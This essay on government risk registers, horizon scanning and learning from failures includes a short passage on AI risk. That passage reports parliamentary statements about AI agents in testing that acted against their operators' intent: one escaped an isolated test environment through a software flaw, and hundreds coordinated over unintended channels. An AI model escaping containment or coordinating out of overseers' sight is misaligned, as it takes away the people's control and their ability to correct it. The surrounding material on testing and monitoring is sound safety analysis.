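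The low figures came from the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003. A government advisory committee had said that a new infectious disease was likely to emerge, but that nobody could yet estimate its likelihood or impact beyond that. The health department still used SARS as its only model, so the assessment treated a threat of unknown size as a small one. This may be worse than putting a risk under review, because a figure of 200 deaths looks like the result of a proper assessment.

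Hallett rejected the claim by several witnesses that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. SARS and MERS, both coronavirus diseases, had broken out in the previous twenty years, so a coronavirus outbreak on the scale of a pandemic was foreseeable. She accepted that influenza was the greatest pandemic risk and that it was rational to include both scenarios, but not that it was rational to leave out everything between them. Her criticism is fair even allowing for hindsight, because officials only needed to ask what would happen if a disease like SARS spread more easily, not to predict this particular virus.

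The two scenarios also treated prevention differently. The influenza scenario left out the effect of any countermeasures, so it had half the population falling ill. The scenario for another new disease assumed that basic contact tracing would contain it. As a result, nobody planned to trace contacts during a pandemic, and Britain had no system it could scale up to test, trace and isolate people.

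A listed risk did not always have a plan, either. Between 2008 and 2019, successive assessments referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked the government for it, received only interim plans from two health agencies, and was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

### Proposals for a wider range of scenarios

In 2021 the Cabinet Office asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review its method of assessing risks. The Academy recommended several scenarios for each risk, less emphasis on likelihood when setting priorities, and a study of how risks affect one another. Hallett agreed and recommended moving away from relying on single worst-case scenarios.

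Katharine Hammond, who had run the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the assessment, told the Inquiry that her staff did not have the capacity to write multiple pandemic scenarios. She also argued that governments cannot plan for everything, so they need capabilities they can adapt quickly. Her second point is right, but a government can only adapt capabilities it already has, and Britain had little contact tracing to build on. As for capacity, paying staff to write three pandemic scenarios would have cost very little compared with the damage the scenarios might have helped to limit.

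Switzerland's civil protection office describes three versions of each hazard, in order of increasing severity, and calculates the risk from the middle one. The most severe version does not determine the score, but it lets planners see what an extreme event might look like. The office also keeps a longer catalogue of possible hazards to choose from.

In the Netherlands, a network of research institutes writes and scores the scenarios, whereas in Britain the department responsible for a risk does. An outside body has less reason to choose a figure that suits a department's budget. MPs suspected British planners of doing this for influenza. But a department may take more notice of a scenario it wrote itself.

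Giving less weight to likelihood is sensible up to a point. Suppose one emergency has a 5% chance of killing 10,000 people and another has a 0.1% chance of killing 820,000. The expected deaths are 500 and 820, so the rarer emergency may deserve more money even though it scores 1 for likelihood and the other scores 4. But planners still need some estimate of likelihood to choose between a rare catastrophe and one that is almost impossible.

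The government has accepted only part of this advice. Its 2022 assessment included more general pandemic scenarios, and it now considers all five routes by which a disease can spread. This helps with unknown pathogens, because a new disease would have to spread by one of these routes. But the national assessment still relies on a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk, as does the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025). The Cabinet Office has also kept the system of lead departments, which Hallett wanted to abolish for emergencies that affect the whole country, though it says it has strengthened its own leadership in such cases.

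Progress on connected risks is harder to see. In July 2019 the government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, warned that the assessment did not capture them well. In March 2026 Jarvis told Parliament that policy makers are encouraged to identify linked and compound risks at every update (Jarvis 2026, *National Security*). The 2019 guidance already included this request but provided no score for combinations, so a power cut during a cyberattack could not rank above either event alone.

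### Planning for consequences whatever the cause

The first provision for unlisted threats is to prepare for *common consequences*, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services. The government keeps stockpiles and expert response teams that it can use in many emergencies. A hospital with a generator can keep operating whether a storm, a saboteur or a software fault has cut off its power, even if nobody listed the cause or estimated its probability.

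Like an engineer's spare strength, this approach works only if the unlisted threat produces a consequence that planners have prepared for, on a scale they can handle. Officials derive those consequences from the listed scenarios, so an omission from the list can also leave a gap in the general plans. Before 2020 no scenario included a national lockdown, and officials had not assessed what one would do to schools, businesses or other medical care. Between February and April 2020 the British economy shrank by 25%, partly because of the lockdown.

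Common-consequence plans also take effect once the damage is under way. They help a hospital treat more patients, but planners usually need to know something about the cause to prevent people from getting hurt or sick in the first place.

### An entry for an unknown disease

The second provision is the entry for "disease X", the World Health Organization's name for a future pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen. The government rates its impact as catastrophic and puts its likelihood at 5–25% over five years. In the scenario, up to half the population falls ill.

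The government's likelihood range is reasonable when checked roughly against history. Hallett's table of past epidemics lists three respiratory pandemics since 1889 that each killed more than 100,000 people in the UK: one that began in 1889, the influenza of 1918 and Covid-19. Three in 137 years is about 2.2% a year, or a 10% chance in any five years. Three events are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval for the five-year chance runs from about 2% to 27%. Starting the count in a pandemic year also raises the average slightly.

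This estimate is possible because disease X belongs to a familiar class of threat, even though nobody can name the pathogen. Planners know how often pandemics have occurred, how diseases spread, and that hospitals will need staff and beds, so they can write a scenario, give it to the health department and buy equipment. Covid-19 was a disease X when it emerged, so a disease X entry in 2019 would have described it much better than either of the scenarios officials used.

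### How the register treats AI

The UK government classes AI as a *chronic* risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The register mainly covers *acute* risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response, while the separate *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers chronic ones. Departments must show how chronic risks make acute ones worse. For example, AI can automate cyberattacks, which makes them faster and easier for less skilled attackers. AI can therefore affect the score of an existing entry without having an entry of its own.

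In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the science department had its own AI risk register, which included such scenarios. He did not say whether the national register would. None of the July additions that the guide describes was a loss-of-control scenario.

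Events that summer made the chronic label look incomplete. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament about several incidents in which AI agents acted in ways their operators did not intend. One agent escaped an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw. In another incident, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through channels nobody had meant them to use. All the incidents arose in testing or development, and Narayan thought existing security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them.

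In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warned that a major incident involving AI agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle. Such a sudden emergency fits the government's definition of an acute risk. AI can also pose a chronic risk by gradually changing jobs and public trust.

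The government is preparing for such an emergency anyway. It has committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological security and one to build a team or system for responding to incidents involving AI agents. It is also considering how to collect reports of near misses. So the government can fund work on a threat that has no entry in the national register. But councils, hospitals and companies use that register for their own planning, and a scenario in one department's register may never reach them. The summer's incidents also weaken any argument that there is too little evidence to write a national entry.

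### Whether to add an entry for everything else

A register could go further and include an entry called "other", because many small omissions can add up. Suppose officials have put 20 threats under review, each with a 0.5% chance of happening within five years. None would score above 2 for likelihood. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one will happen is about 9.5%, which is in the same band as disease X.

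Officials could estimate the likelihood of an "other" event by counting past surprises. Since the first public register in 2008, at least two disruptive events have had no entry of their own: the ash cloud of 2010 and the digital outage of 2024. At that rate, the chance of another within five years is about 43%, with a 95% range from 6% to 87%. This is a rough estimate of how often unlisted events occur, and it is of little use for judging the chance of a catastrophe, since neither event was one.

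The main objection to an "other" entry is that nobody would know what to do with it. A health minister can prepare for Disease X by planning for beds, tests and vaccines, but it isn't clear which minister should be responsible for "other". Officials could also claim that the entry covered every danger, and change none of their plans. Any impact score would be arbitrary, because the entry would include everything from a week of cancelled flights to the collapse of the state.

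Entries like disease X are therefore better wherever a class of threats has some history or a common mechanism. For other threats, the government could publish the risks it has put under review and explain why, unless secrecy is essential. Outside experts could then supply missing evidence or object to an exclusion, as earth scientists might have done for volcanic ash.

An "other" entry would still be worth adding if the Cabinet Office owned it and used it to test the common-consequence plans. The Cabinet Office could run an exercise in which three regions lose telephones, card payments and deliveries for a month, without telling the participants why. The exercise would show which of their plans still worked when they did not know the cause.

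## Scanning for new threats and scoring the scans

An "other" entry in a risk register leaves room for unlisted threats but does not identify them. Governments look for them through *horizon scanning*, which *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* defines as a systematic search for significant threats and opportunities that a field does not yet recognise well. Conservationists, health services and intelligence agencies have scanned this way for years, but few have checked how well their old scans did.

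### From weak signals to a named owner

England's scan for new medical technologies is a useful example because its results go to a customer with a deadline. *Ready for the future?*, a survey of European systems, describes the government-funded centre that began the scan in Birmingham in 1998. The centre looked for new treatments and tests, but a scan for threats can follow the same steps.

The centre's staff gathered *weak signals*, early signs of a change that may come to nothing. They read journals and other organisations' scans, met companies to discuss products in development, and searched a database set up by the health department and the drug industry. They selected products likely to have a significant effect on patients or the health service within two to three years. They sent the results to NICE, which advises the health service on which treatments to pay for. NICE expected a short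 report at least 20 months before a product's launch, so that it had time for an assessment.

Filtering is harder when a signal contradicts what experts believe. The Government Office for Science suggests asking how reliable and independent each source is, whether the information is really surprising, and whether other sources confirm it. Independence is easy to misjudge, because five newspaper stories that look like separate signals may all repeat one scientist's warning.

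In many scans, experts then vote on the remaining topics. In *A 2021 Horizon Scan of Emerging Global Biological Conservation Issues* (Sutherland, Atkinson and colleagues, 2020), 25 scientists and practitioners submitted 97 topics and chose 15. They used a version of the *Delphi method*, in which experts score each topic privately, see how the group scored it, and score it again. Experts usually score a topic on both how new it is and how large its effects could be.

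Averaging panellists' scores can screen out the new threats a scan is meant to find. Suppose one of 25 panellists knows of a serious new danger and scores it 10 out of 10, while the others have never heard of it and give it 2. Its average is 2.3, so it ranks below any familiar topic that everyone scores 5. A panel can reduce this problem by discussing the topics with the widest spread of scores before it drops any.

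### Why a long, vague list scores well

Suppose two scans are published, and eight serious new threats emerge over the next ten years. The first scan has ten precise entries, such as "a fungus resistant to all current drugs spreads between hospitals". The second has a hundred vague ones, such as "new health challenges".

| | Short, precise list | Long, vague list |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 10 | 100 |
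| Entries that matched something | 4 | 30 |
| False alarms | 6 | 70 |
| New threats foreseen | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| New threats missed | 4 | 1 |
| Average lead time | 3 years | 6 years |
| Foreseen threats that anyone acted on | 3 | 0 |

The long list has 30 hits and only one miss. But if a vague topic picked at random has a 30% chance of matching something within ten years, a hundred random topics would also produce about 30 hits, so the long list's hits are no evidence of skill. If a precise topic has only a 5% chance, ten random ones would produce four or more hits about once in 1,000 tries. The short list also takes much less time to use. If each entry takes a month to investigate, the short list requires 2.5 months of work for each threat foreseen, compared with 14 for the long list.

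A fair scorer therefore needs to know, before the results are in, what would count as a hit for each entry and by what date. The scorer also needs a list of the threats that did emerge, drawn up by people who have not seen the scan, because otherwise nobody will notice the threats the scan missed. Some warnings that look like false alarms deserve credit too, because they led officials to fix a fault before it caused a disaster.

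Attaching probabilities to vague entries makes them easier to score, but rare threats remain hard to score. The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. If a forecaster gives ten threats a 10% chance each and one occurs, the score is 0.09. Someone who dismissed all ten as impossible would score 0.10, which is barely worse, even though one of them happened.

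AI models make it very easy to produce long lists of threats, so false alarms matter even more when a model does the scanning. Testing a model on past events is also difficult, because a model trained on recent text has already read about Covid-19. If it picks out the danger from papers published in 2018, that proves little. Testers need a model whose training data ends before the test period, or a dated list of predictions that they keep sealed until the outcomes are known.

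### The track record of scans

*Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known check on a scan. It traced the 15 topics from the first global conservation scan, in 2009, through scientific papers and the news. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, appeared to have had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects, and three had not emerged.

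That is 11 of 15 topics with at least moderate effects, which looks impressive given that few conservationists knew about them in 2009. But the scanners were judging their own scan, and they partly measured attention, which a well-publicised scan can itself create. The review also covered only the topics on the scan's list, so it could not count important issues that the scan had missed. A stronger test would compare the topics a panel chose with those it rejected. The 2021 scan rejected 82 topics, and if these turn out to matter as often as the 15 chosen, the vote did not help to identify the important ones.

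*PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) examined 338 medical technologies that Spain's scan had flagged between 2016 and 2023. About two-thirds came from the scan's three main sources. Of these, 31% later received a full official assessment, always three years after being flagged. This is good evidence that the scan gives useful lead time, but weaker evidence that it is accurate, because the 31% doesn't account for technologies the scan missed, and officials may have assessed some technologies because the scan had flagged them.

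False alarms are easiest to count in systems that watch for disease outbreaks. *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention* pooled studies of these systems and estimated that 36% of alerts were correct, with a 95% range of 14% to 66%. Individual results ranged from 6% to 95%. Systems that relied on text messages did best, while only 6–7% of alerts were correct in systems for influenza and Ebola. At 6%, staff investigate about 16 false alarms for every real outbreak. That may still be worthwhile for Ebola if each check takes little effort, but staff will find it hard to keep taking alerts seriously after so many false ones.

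Long-range political forecasts have done worse. Since 1997 the US National Intelligence Council, which writes long-term analysis for the government, has published *Global Trends* reports that look 15 to 20 years ahead. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, reviewed them in 2012. *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (The Monkey Cage, 2012) quotes them as saying that most experts do only slightly better than chance even five years ahead. According to the Washington Examiner's *The World of 2030*, they concluded that the reports tend to treat "the conventional wisdom of the present as the blueprint for the future". For example, the article says, the council's analysts were preoccupied with energy scarcity until the North American oil and gas boom, then forecast American energy independence.

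The reports got some things right. In 1997 the analysts predicted that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq by 2010, which came true because of an American invasion. They also saw that terrorism was growing. But a report written before September 2001 mentioned neither al-Qaeda nor an attack on American soil, according to The Washington Times (2012). Horowitz and Tetlock's review criticizes the reports using examples and gives no overall hit rate. Wirtz and George later looked back at the council's forecast for 2025 and found that scholars had spent little time on why some developments "escape notice altogether" (*Assessing Futures Intelligence*, Political Science Quarterly, 2022).

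The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, asks experts to rate global risks by likelihood and impact. Its managing director writes in *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) that the report does not offer predictions, which makes it hard to score. Network researchers have come closest to testing the ratings. *Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (2013) used the judgements of 1,000 of the Forum's experts to build a model in which one risk can set off another, and fitted it to a record of risks that had materialised. *Evolution of Threats in the Global Risk Network* (2018) reports that this model outperformed 60 alternatives, including one that used only the experts' likelihoods. Rating risks singly therefore seems to miss something important about how they combine, although a model that fits past events well may still forecast badly.

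### Pandemic warnings before 2020

Foresight reports warned of a pandemic many times before Covid-19. In its 2004 forecast for 2020, the US National Intelligence Council named a pandemic as one of the few things that could stop globalisation. In its next report, in 2008, the council described a new respiratory disease that might come from bird flu or a SARS coronavirus and would probably start where many people live close to animals, as in parts of China. In September 2019, a monitoring board convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people.

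In 2007 and 2008, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked pandemics among the five risks with the greatest impact, according to GARP's *The World Economic Forum on Pandemic Alert*. By January 2020, infectious disease had fallen to tenth. Granados Franco (2020), who led that year's report, announced on 15 January that the five most likely risks were all environmental. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency over the new coronavirus 15 days later.

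The ranking by likelihood was not necessarily wrong, despite the embarrassing timing, since extreme weather is more likely than a pandemic in any given decade. Pandemics' fall in the impact ranking is harder to defend, because they had not become less deadly.

Whether to count the earlier warnings as hits depends on how precise they were. Pandemics recur often enough that a prediction of another one was very likely to come true over a long period, but a health minister could learn little from it about what to buy. The 2008 description was much better, because a planner who took it seriously would have prepared for a coronavirus as well as for influenza, which the Covid-19 Inquiry found British planners had not done.

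But they had acted on the influenza warnings. In 2012 Chatham House classed flu pandemics as "known and prepared for". British officials had also seen a pandemic turn out milder than they feared. In 2009 the health department gave journalists a worst case of 65,000 deaths from swine flu, and the final number was just over 450, according to Parallel Parliament. Many people concluded that the government had exaggerated, although the worst case was not a forecast. Such an episode can make the next warning less persuasive, though nobody has shown that it did here.

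### What people had written about volcanic ash

Ash from an Icelandic volcano closed European airspace in April 2010. A similar disruption had occurred in November 2004, when another Icelandic volcano, Grímsvötn, sent ash as far as the Black Sea. Airlines rerouted or cancelled flights, and controllers closed large areas of airspace. In 2005 ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, reported that parts of the international warning procedure had not worked as planned. It also reported that Europe, unlike the North Atlantic region, had no contingency plan for managing air traffic around ash.

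Airlines showed little interest in a 2008 volcanic ash exercise. Only Air France and KLM took part, according to AIN's *Charter Operators Take Part in Volcanic Ash Exercise* (2011). In 2009 the British government dropped volcanic ash from its national risk assessment. Yet eruptions like the one in 2010 happen in Iceland every 20 to 40 years, a volcanologist notes in University College London's *Experts warn of future volcanic eruptions and possible flight disruption*. Existing plans covered about three days of disruption, according to Chatham House.

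The response to the eruption was quick. In April 2011, 77 airlines took part in an exercise, and European air traffic managers calculated that 70% of flights could have operated under the revised rules, three times as many as during the real eruption. But the exercise did not test a long closure, and someone closely involved told Chatham House that there was still "no plan – A or B" for an event lasting more than a week. In November 2025 participants simulated an eruption of Katla, a larger volcano. It was the fifth exercise in a row in which no country closed its airspace, according to ICAO (2026).

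### Failure to see and failure to act

People explain bad surprises in two ways. Either nobody saw the threat coming, or somebody did and the people in charge did nothing.

FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, favours the first explanation for the ash cloud. It argues that volcanologists, engine makers and airlines around the world each had part of the knowledge needed to plan for such an eruption, but nobody had put it together. The experts at University College London also blamed a failure to recognise the threat in advance, although they added that the aviation industry had understood it well before 2010. The 2005 report settles much of this, because in it ICAO's own specialists described a similar ash cloud and pointed out the lack of a plan five years before the closure. The main failure inside aviation was therefore not acting on what its specialists had reported.

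The answer is less clear for the British government. The Geological Society's *Submission to House of Commons Science and Technology Committee* (2010) reports that some earth scientists said they had warned officials for years and that officials had taken little notice. But the national assessment was classified, and Andrew Miller, who chaired the committee, was certain that earth scientists would have been "knocking at the Minister's door" if they had seen ash removed from it. The chief scientific adviser, who might have objected from inside government, had little to do with its horizon scanning. Officials may have missed the danger because of how they had organised the assessment.

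Other cases are better examples of a failure to see a threat. Before 2011, scientists did not think the part of the fault that ruptured off Japan that year could produce so large an earthquake. The September 2001 attacks are a mixed case, because analysts saw the trend but not what it could lead to.

Most inquiries blame a failure to act on warnings, but there is reason to discount this a little. After a disaster, investigators search for earlier warnings and nearly always find some, because experts issue so many. They rarely count the equally confident warnings that came to nothing. If only 36% of a system's alerts are correct, an official who ignores one will usually turn out to have been right. A fairer test is whether the ignored warning was better supported than others that arrived at the same time, and how much a response would have cost. Aviation did badly on both counts, because volcanic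 ash had already crossed Europe once and a contingency plan would have cost very little compared with the £1 billion that airlines lost.

Scans can make action more likely. Sutherland and colleagues found that 12 conservation organisations had become more aware of most of the 2009 topics and more involved in them, though some of this would have happened anyway. Comparing responses may also help. When conservation organisations reviewed one another's responses to 15 emerging issues, many decided to do more about eight of them.

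### Estimating how many threats are still unlisted

A scan's hit rate does not show how many threats it missed. The short list in the table missed four threats, but its hit rate, four hits in ten entries, would be the same if it had missed 40.

The share of past threats that a scan missed is more informative. The short list missed four of eight, so its readers might expect one unlisted threat to emerge for each listed one that does. But with only eight cases, the 95% range for the share missed is 16% to 84%, or from about one unlisted threat for every five listed ones to about five for every one. The share also doesn't measure how bad the unlisted threats will be and, like Lloyd's count of past surprises, it leaves out harm that has not yet surfaced.

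Two separate scans can give a rough estimate of how many threats both missed, without waiting ten years. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them, and seeing what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose one panel lists 20 genuine threats, another lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first panel found 10 of the second panel's 15, or two-thirds. If it found two-thirds of all threats, there are 30 in total. Together the panels listed 25 different threats, so about five are missing.

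This works only if the panels search independently. If they read the same journals and their lists share 12 threats instead of 10, the same calculation gives a total of 25. They have listed 23 of those, so only two seem to be missing. Panels that think alike will seem to have found nearly everything. Even with independent panels, the estimate of five missing threats is better treated as a minimum, because neither panel can find a threat that has not yet produced any signal.

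## Correcting margins from failures

People may first learn of a threat that every scan missed when something breaks. Engineers and regulators can then look for the cause, warn others who run the same risk, and change the inadequate rule or margin. Using failures to correct the size of a margin is called *failure feedback*. It can also justify a smaller margin after long experience.

### Cutting the safety factor for pressure vessels

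Early boilers and other pressure vessels often exploded, according to *Pressure vessel safety*, a history of the American rules for them. In 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) formed a committee to write standard specifications, and the first edition of its code appeared in 1914. In the foreword to the 1943 edition, ASME explained that the rules left a margin for deterioration in service, and that the committee took account of better materials and evidence from experience.

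The code's main safety factor is the stress that breaks the metal divided by the highest stress a designer may allow. It started at 5. During the Second World War the committee accepted 4 for vessels that met extra requirements. It mainly wanted to save steel, though some boilers had already run at 4 in the 1930s with yearly inspections. The committee made the change permanent after the war. In 1999 it reduced the factor to 3.5, which The Hendrix Group's *Adjusting the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2000) attributes to half a century of progress in steelmaking, welding, inspection and knowledge of how metal resists cracking. For a steel that breaks at 420 megapascals, the permitted stress rose from 84 to 105 and then to 120, so a vessel's walls could be about 30% thinner than under the original rule.

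The wartime cut was partly a gamble, but so many vessels were in use that if a factor of 4 had been too low, some would have burst and the committee could have gone back to 5. The 1999 cut had better support, because engineers could name what had improved. The code also requires a higher factor for equipment that needs fewer quality checks. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a factor of 3 for nuclear components and 5 for heating boilers.

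### Stretching a bridge design too far

Bridge builders have often increased their safety margins only after a collapse. In December 1879 a storm blew the highest girders of Scotland's Tay Bridge into the river, along with a train carrying 75 passengers. The engineer Henry Petroski recounts in American Scientist (2004) that the designer had assumed a maximum wind force barely one-fifth of what may have hit the bridge that night. Later truss bridges had to be designed to withstand much stronger winds.

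According to Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle*, Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents in 1977. They noticed that the most dramatic bridge collapses had come about 30 years apart.

| Year | Bridge | How designers had stretched earlier practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, England | Joined cast-iron beams to span almost 100 feet, the longest of their type |
| 1879 | Tay, Scotland | Built the world's longest bridge with weak bracing against wind |
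| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Planned the longest cantilever span in the world, at 1,800 feet |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, United States | Made a long suspension bridge unusually narrow and slender |
| 1970 | Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | Used steel box girders, which collapsed during construction |

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge is the clearest example of how success can lead engineers to reduce a safety margin. In the nineteenth century John Roebling studied suspension bridges that wind had destroyed, and added diagonal cables to steady his own. Later designers left these cables out because they thought them unnecessary. During the 1930s they also made roadways narrower and shallower, and by the end of the decade several bridges were moving in ways nobody had expected. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge then broke apart in a 42-mile-per-hour wind. Its designers had not considered how wind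 could set a slender roadway swinging, so the strength they had provided against other loads did not save it. Sibly and Walker blamed such collapses on "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour", after engineers had forgotten the limits within which their methods worked.

The 30-year interval is much less certain than this explanation. Sibly and Walker suggested that one generation of engineers might fail to pass its lessons to the next, but admitted that the pattern could be coincidence. Petroski used it to predict a major failure around 2000, probably of a cable-stayed bridge. None fell, but London's new Millennium Bridge had to close in June 2000 because it swayed under pedestrians, and Petroski counted this as fulfilling the prediction. That is generous, since the earlier bridges had collapsed and this one reopened after repairs. Petroski also observed, in *Case Histories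 and the Study of Structural Failures* (1995), that engineers seem to heed past failures least during long periods of rapid technical progress, an observation that does not depend on a fixed interval.

### What a record without failures can prove

The inspector who approved the Dee bridge virtually admitted that he had done so because similar bridges were standing. How much such a record proves depends on its length. If the chance of failure in each trial is *p*, and trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

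(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20. After 100 trials without failure, the bound is about 3%. Showing that the chance of failure is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million trials without failure, or about 4.7 million if one of them fails.

The most critical software cannot be allowed anywhere near that many failures. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement that some aircraft systems fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. The requirement is not excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that an assessor with no prior knowledge, who has watched a program run for some period without failing, should give it an even chance of running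 that long again. To give it an even chance of lasting a billion hours, the assessor would therefore need to watch it run for a billion hours without failing, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem, because testers tend to find the frequent faults first. In one set of data, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault. Programmers cannot easily add a safety factor as bridge builders do. Software usually fails on a particular combination of inputs rather than because some measurable load is too high, so there is no obvious quantity in which to add spare strength.

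A good record with earlier products gives only a little assurance about a new one. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and the assessor began with no opinion about it, the chance that it fails next time is 1 in 12, even if the new product is as similar to the old ones as they were to each other.

Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought their basic message still held. Faster computers had made far longer simulated tests possible, but the main doubt then became whether the test set-up was right. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Some very reliable software exists, such as the programs in American telephone switches, but its owners learned how reliable it was by running many copies for years.

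### Adding prior knowledge cautiously

An assessor who already has good reason to trust a design should need less testing, but the assessor's starting opinion could then decide the result. *Conservative Bayesian inference* reduces this risk. The assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend and assumes the worst about everything else. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied this method to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

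American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/*n* rule, a self-driving car needs 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. Suppose that its makers are already 90% confident that it is a hundred times safer than a human driver. The worst case for the other 10% is that the car is only just more dangerous than a human driver, because that would take the most miles to rule out. The odds that the car is safer are then 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Roughly doubling the odds takes 69 million miles without a death. If the makers start with only 10% confidence, they need 476 million.

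The saving therefore depends on how well the 90% is justified. It also shrinks when the car changes. If the makers are 99% sure that a new version is no worse than one that has already driven 69 million miles without a death, the new version needs another 19 million miles. If they are only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million.

Engineers can also learn more from each trial by testing the parts separately. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. In a simplified example, three sensors miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters, and the car brakes if at least two see the pedestrian. If the sensors fail independently, the car will miss about 1 pedestrian in 90,000. Showing this by testing the whole car would take about 100 times as many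 encounters. But if fog blinded all three sensors in 1 encounter in 10,000, the true failure rate would be about ten times higher, and there would be a 90% chance that the 1,000 test encounters included no such fog.

### The chance that the next incident is of a new kind

An organisation with many small failures can ask how often they still surprise it. The *Good-Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, puts the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind at roughly

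number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of incidents

This is a special case of the formula in *Strong Consistency of the Good-Turing Estimator*. If an airline has recorded 200 incidents, and 12 kinds of incident have each happened once, the estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 12/200, or 6%. This is because, if we treat each of the 200 incidents in turn as the last to occur, it would have been the first of its kind in 12 cases.

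The estimate depends on how finely the airline sorts its incidents. Nearly every incident is new if the airline treats each bird strike as different because the birds were different, and almost none is if it files everything under "mechanical" or "human". The estimate also doesn't measure severity, so it would be 6% whether the unseen kinds of incident were minor cabin faults or the loss of a wing.

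Researchers have begun to use the idea to test AI systems. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) give an upper bound on the chance that the next test will show a new kind of failure. A developer who checks the result after every test and stops at the first good one may have been lucky, but this bound remains valid however often the developer checks. Li, Hays and colleagues tried it on about 5,000 records of AI coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 kinds. It took about 3,000 sessions on average to establish, with 95% confidence, that the next session had less than a 10% chance of showing a new kind of failure. They warn that no amount of sampling can limit the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

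*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the estimate to situations that a machine-learning system has met too few times to be reliable, as well as those it has never met. This could suit self-driving cars, which record many situations. Even then, their designers can never completely disregard things missing from their models (*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, 2023).

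### Near-miss reporting in aviation

Aviation has the strongest system for learning from failures. Accident investigators look for causes rather than someone to punish, and they publish what they find. Regulators can then order every operator of an aircraft type to inspect or replace a part.

The industry also learns from accidents that almost happened. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for sharing the warning with other airlines.

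In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up a confidential reporting system for pilots, controllers and others. NASA runs it because people may not want to admit mistakes to the agency that can take away their licence. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally does not penalise someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. The system excludes accidents and crimes. It has collected roughly two million reports.

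Collecting evidence prevents accidents only if someone acts on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents, found that helicopters and airliners there had come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically 85 times since October 2021. The airport had handled about 944,000 commercial flights over that period without a collision. By the 3/*n* rule, that record alone was consistent with a rate as high as 1 in 315,000 flights, or nearly one collision a year. The near misses were a much clearer warning, but the Federal Aviation Administration did not act on them in time.

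Near misses are better evidence of where the danger lies than of how large it is. If 1 in 100 of the 85 near misses would normally end in a collision, the expected number of collisions at the airport over the period was 0.85. If the share was 1 in 10,000, the expected number was less than 0.01.

### When feedback works

Correcting margins from failures requires many trials. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, and banks can check their models every trading day, but a new rocket may fly only a few times. Someone must also survive the failure and be able to learn from it. An air crash may kill everyone on board, but investigators can still study it, and the industry still has other aircraft and the money to make changes.

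The reports have to be honest and detailed. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should brake. It can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. They show that if the log records only that the monitor failed, and not how, even an assessor who tries to be cautious may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

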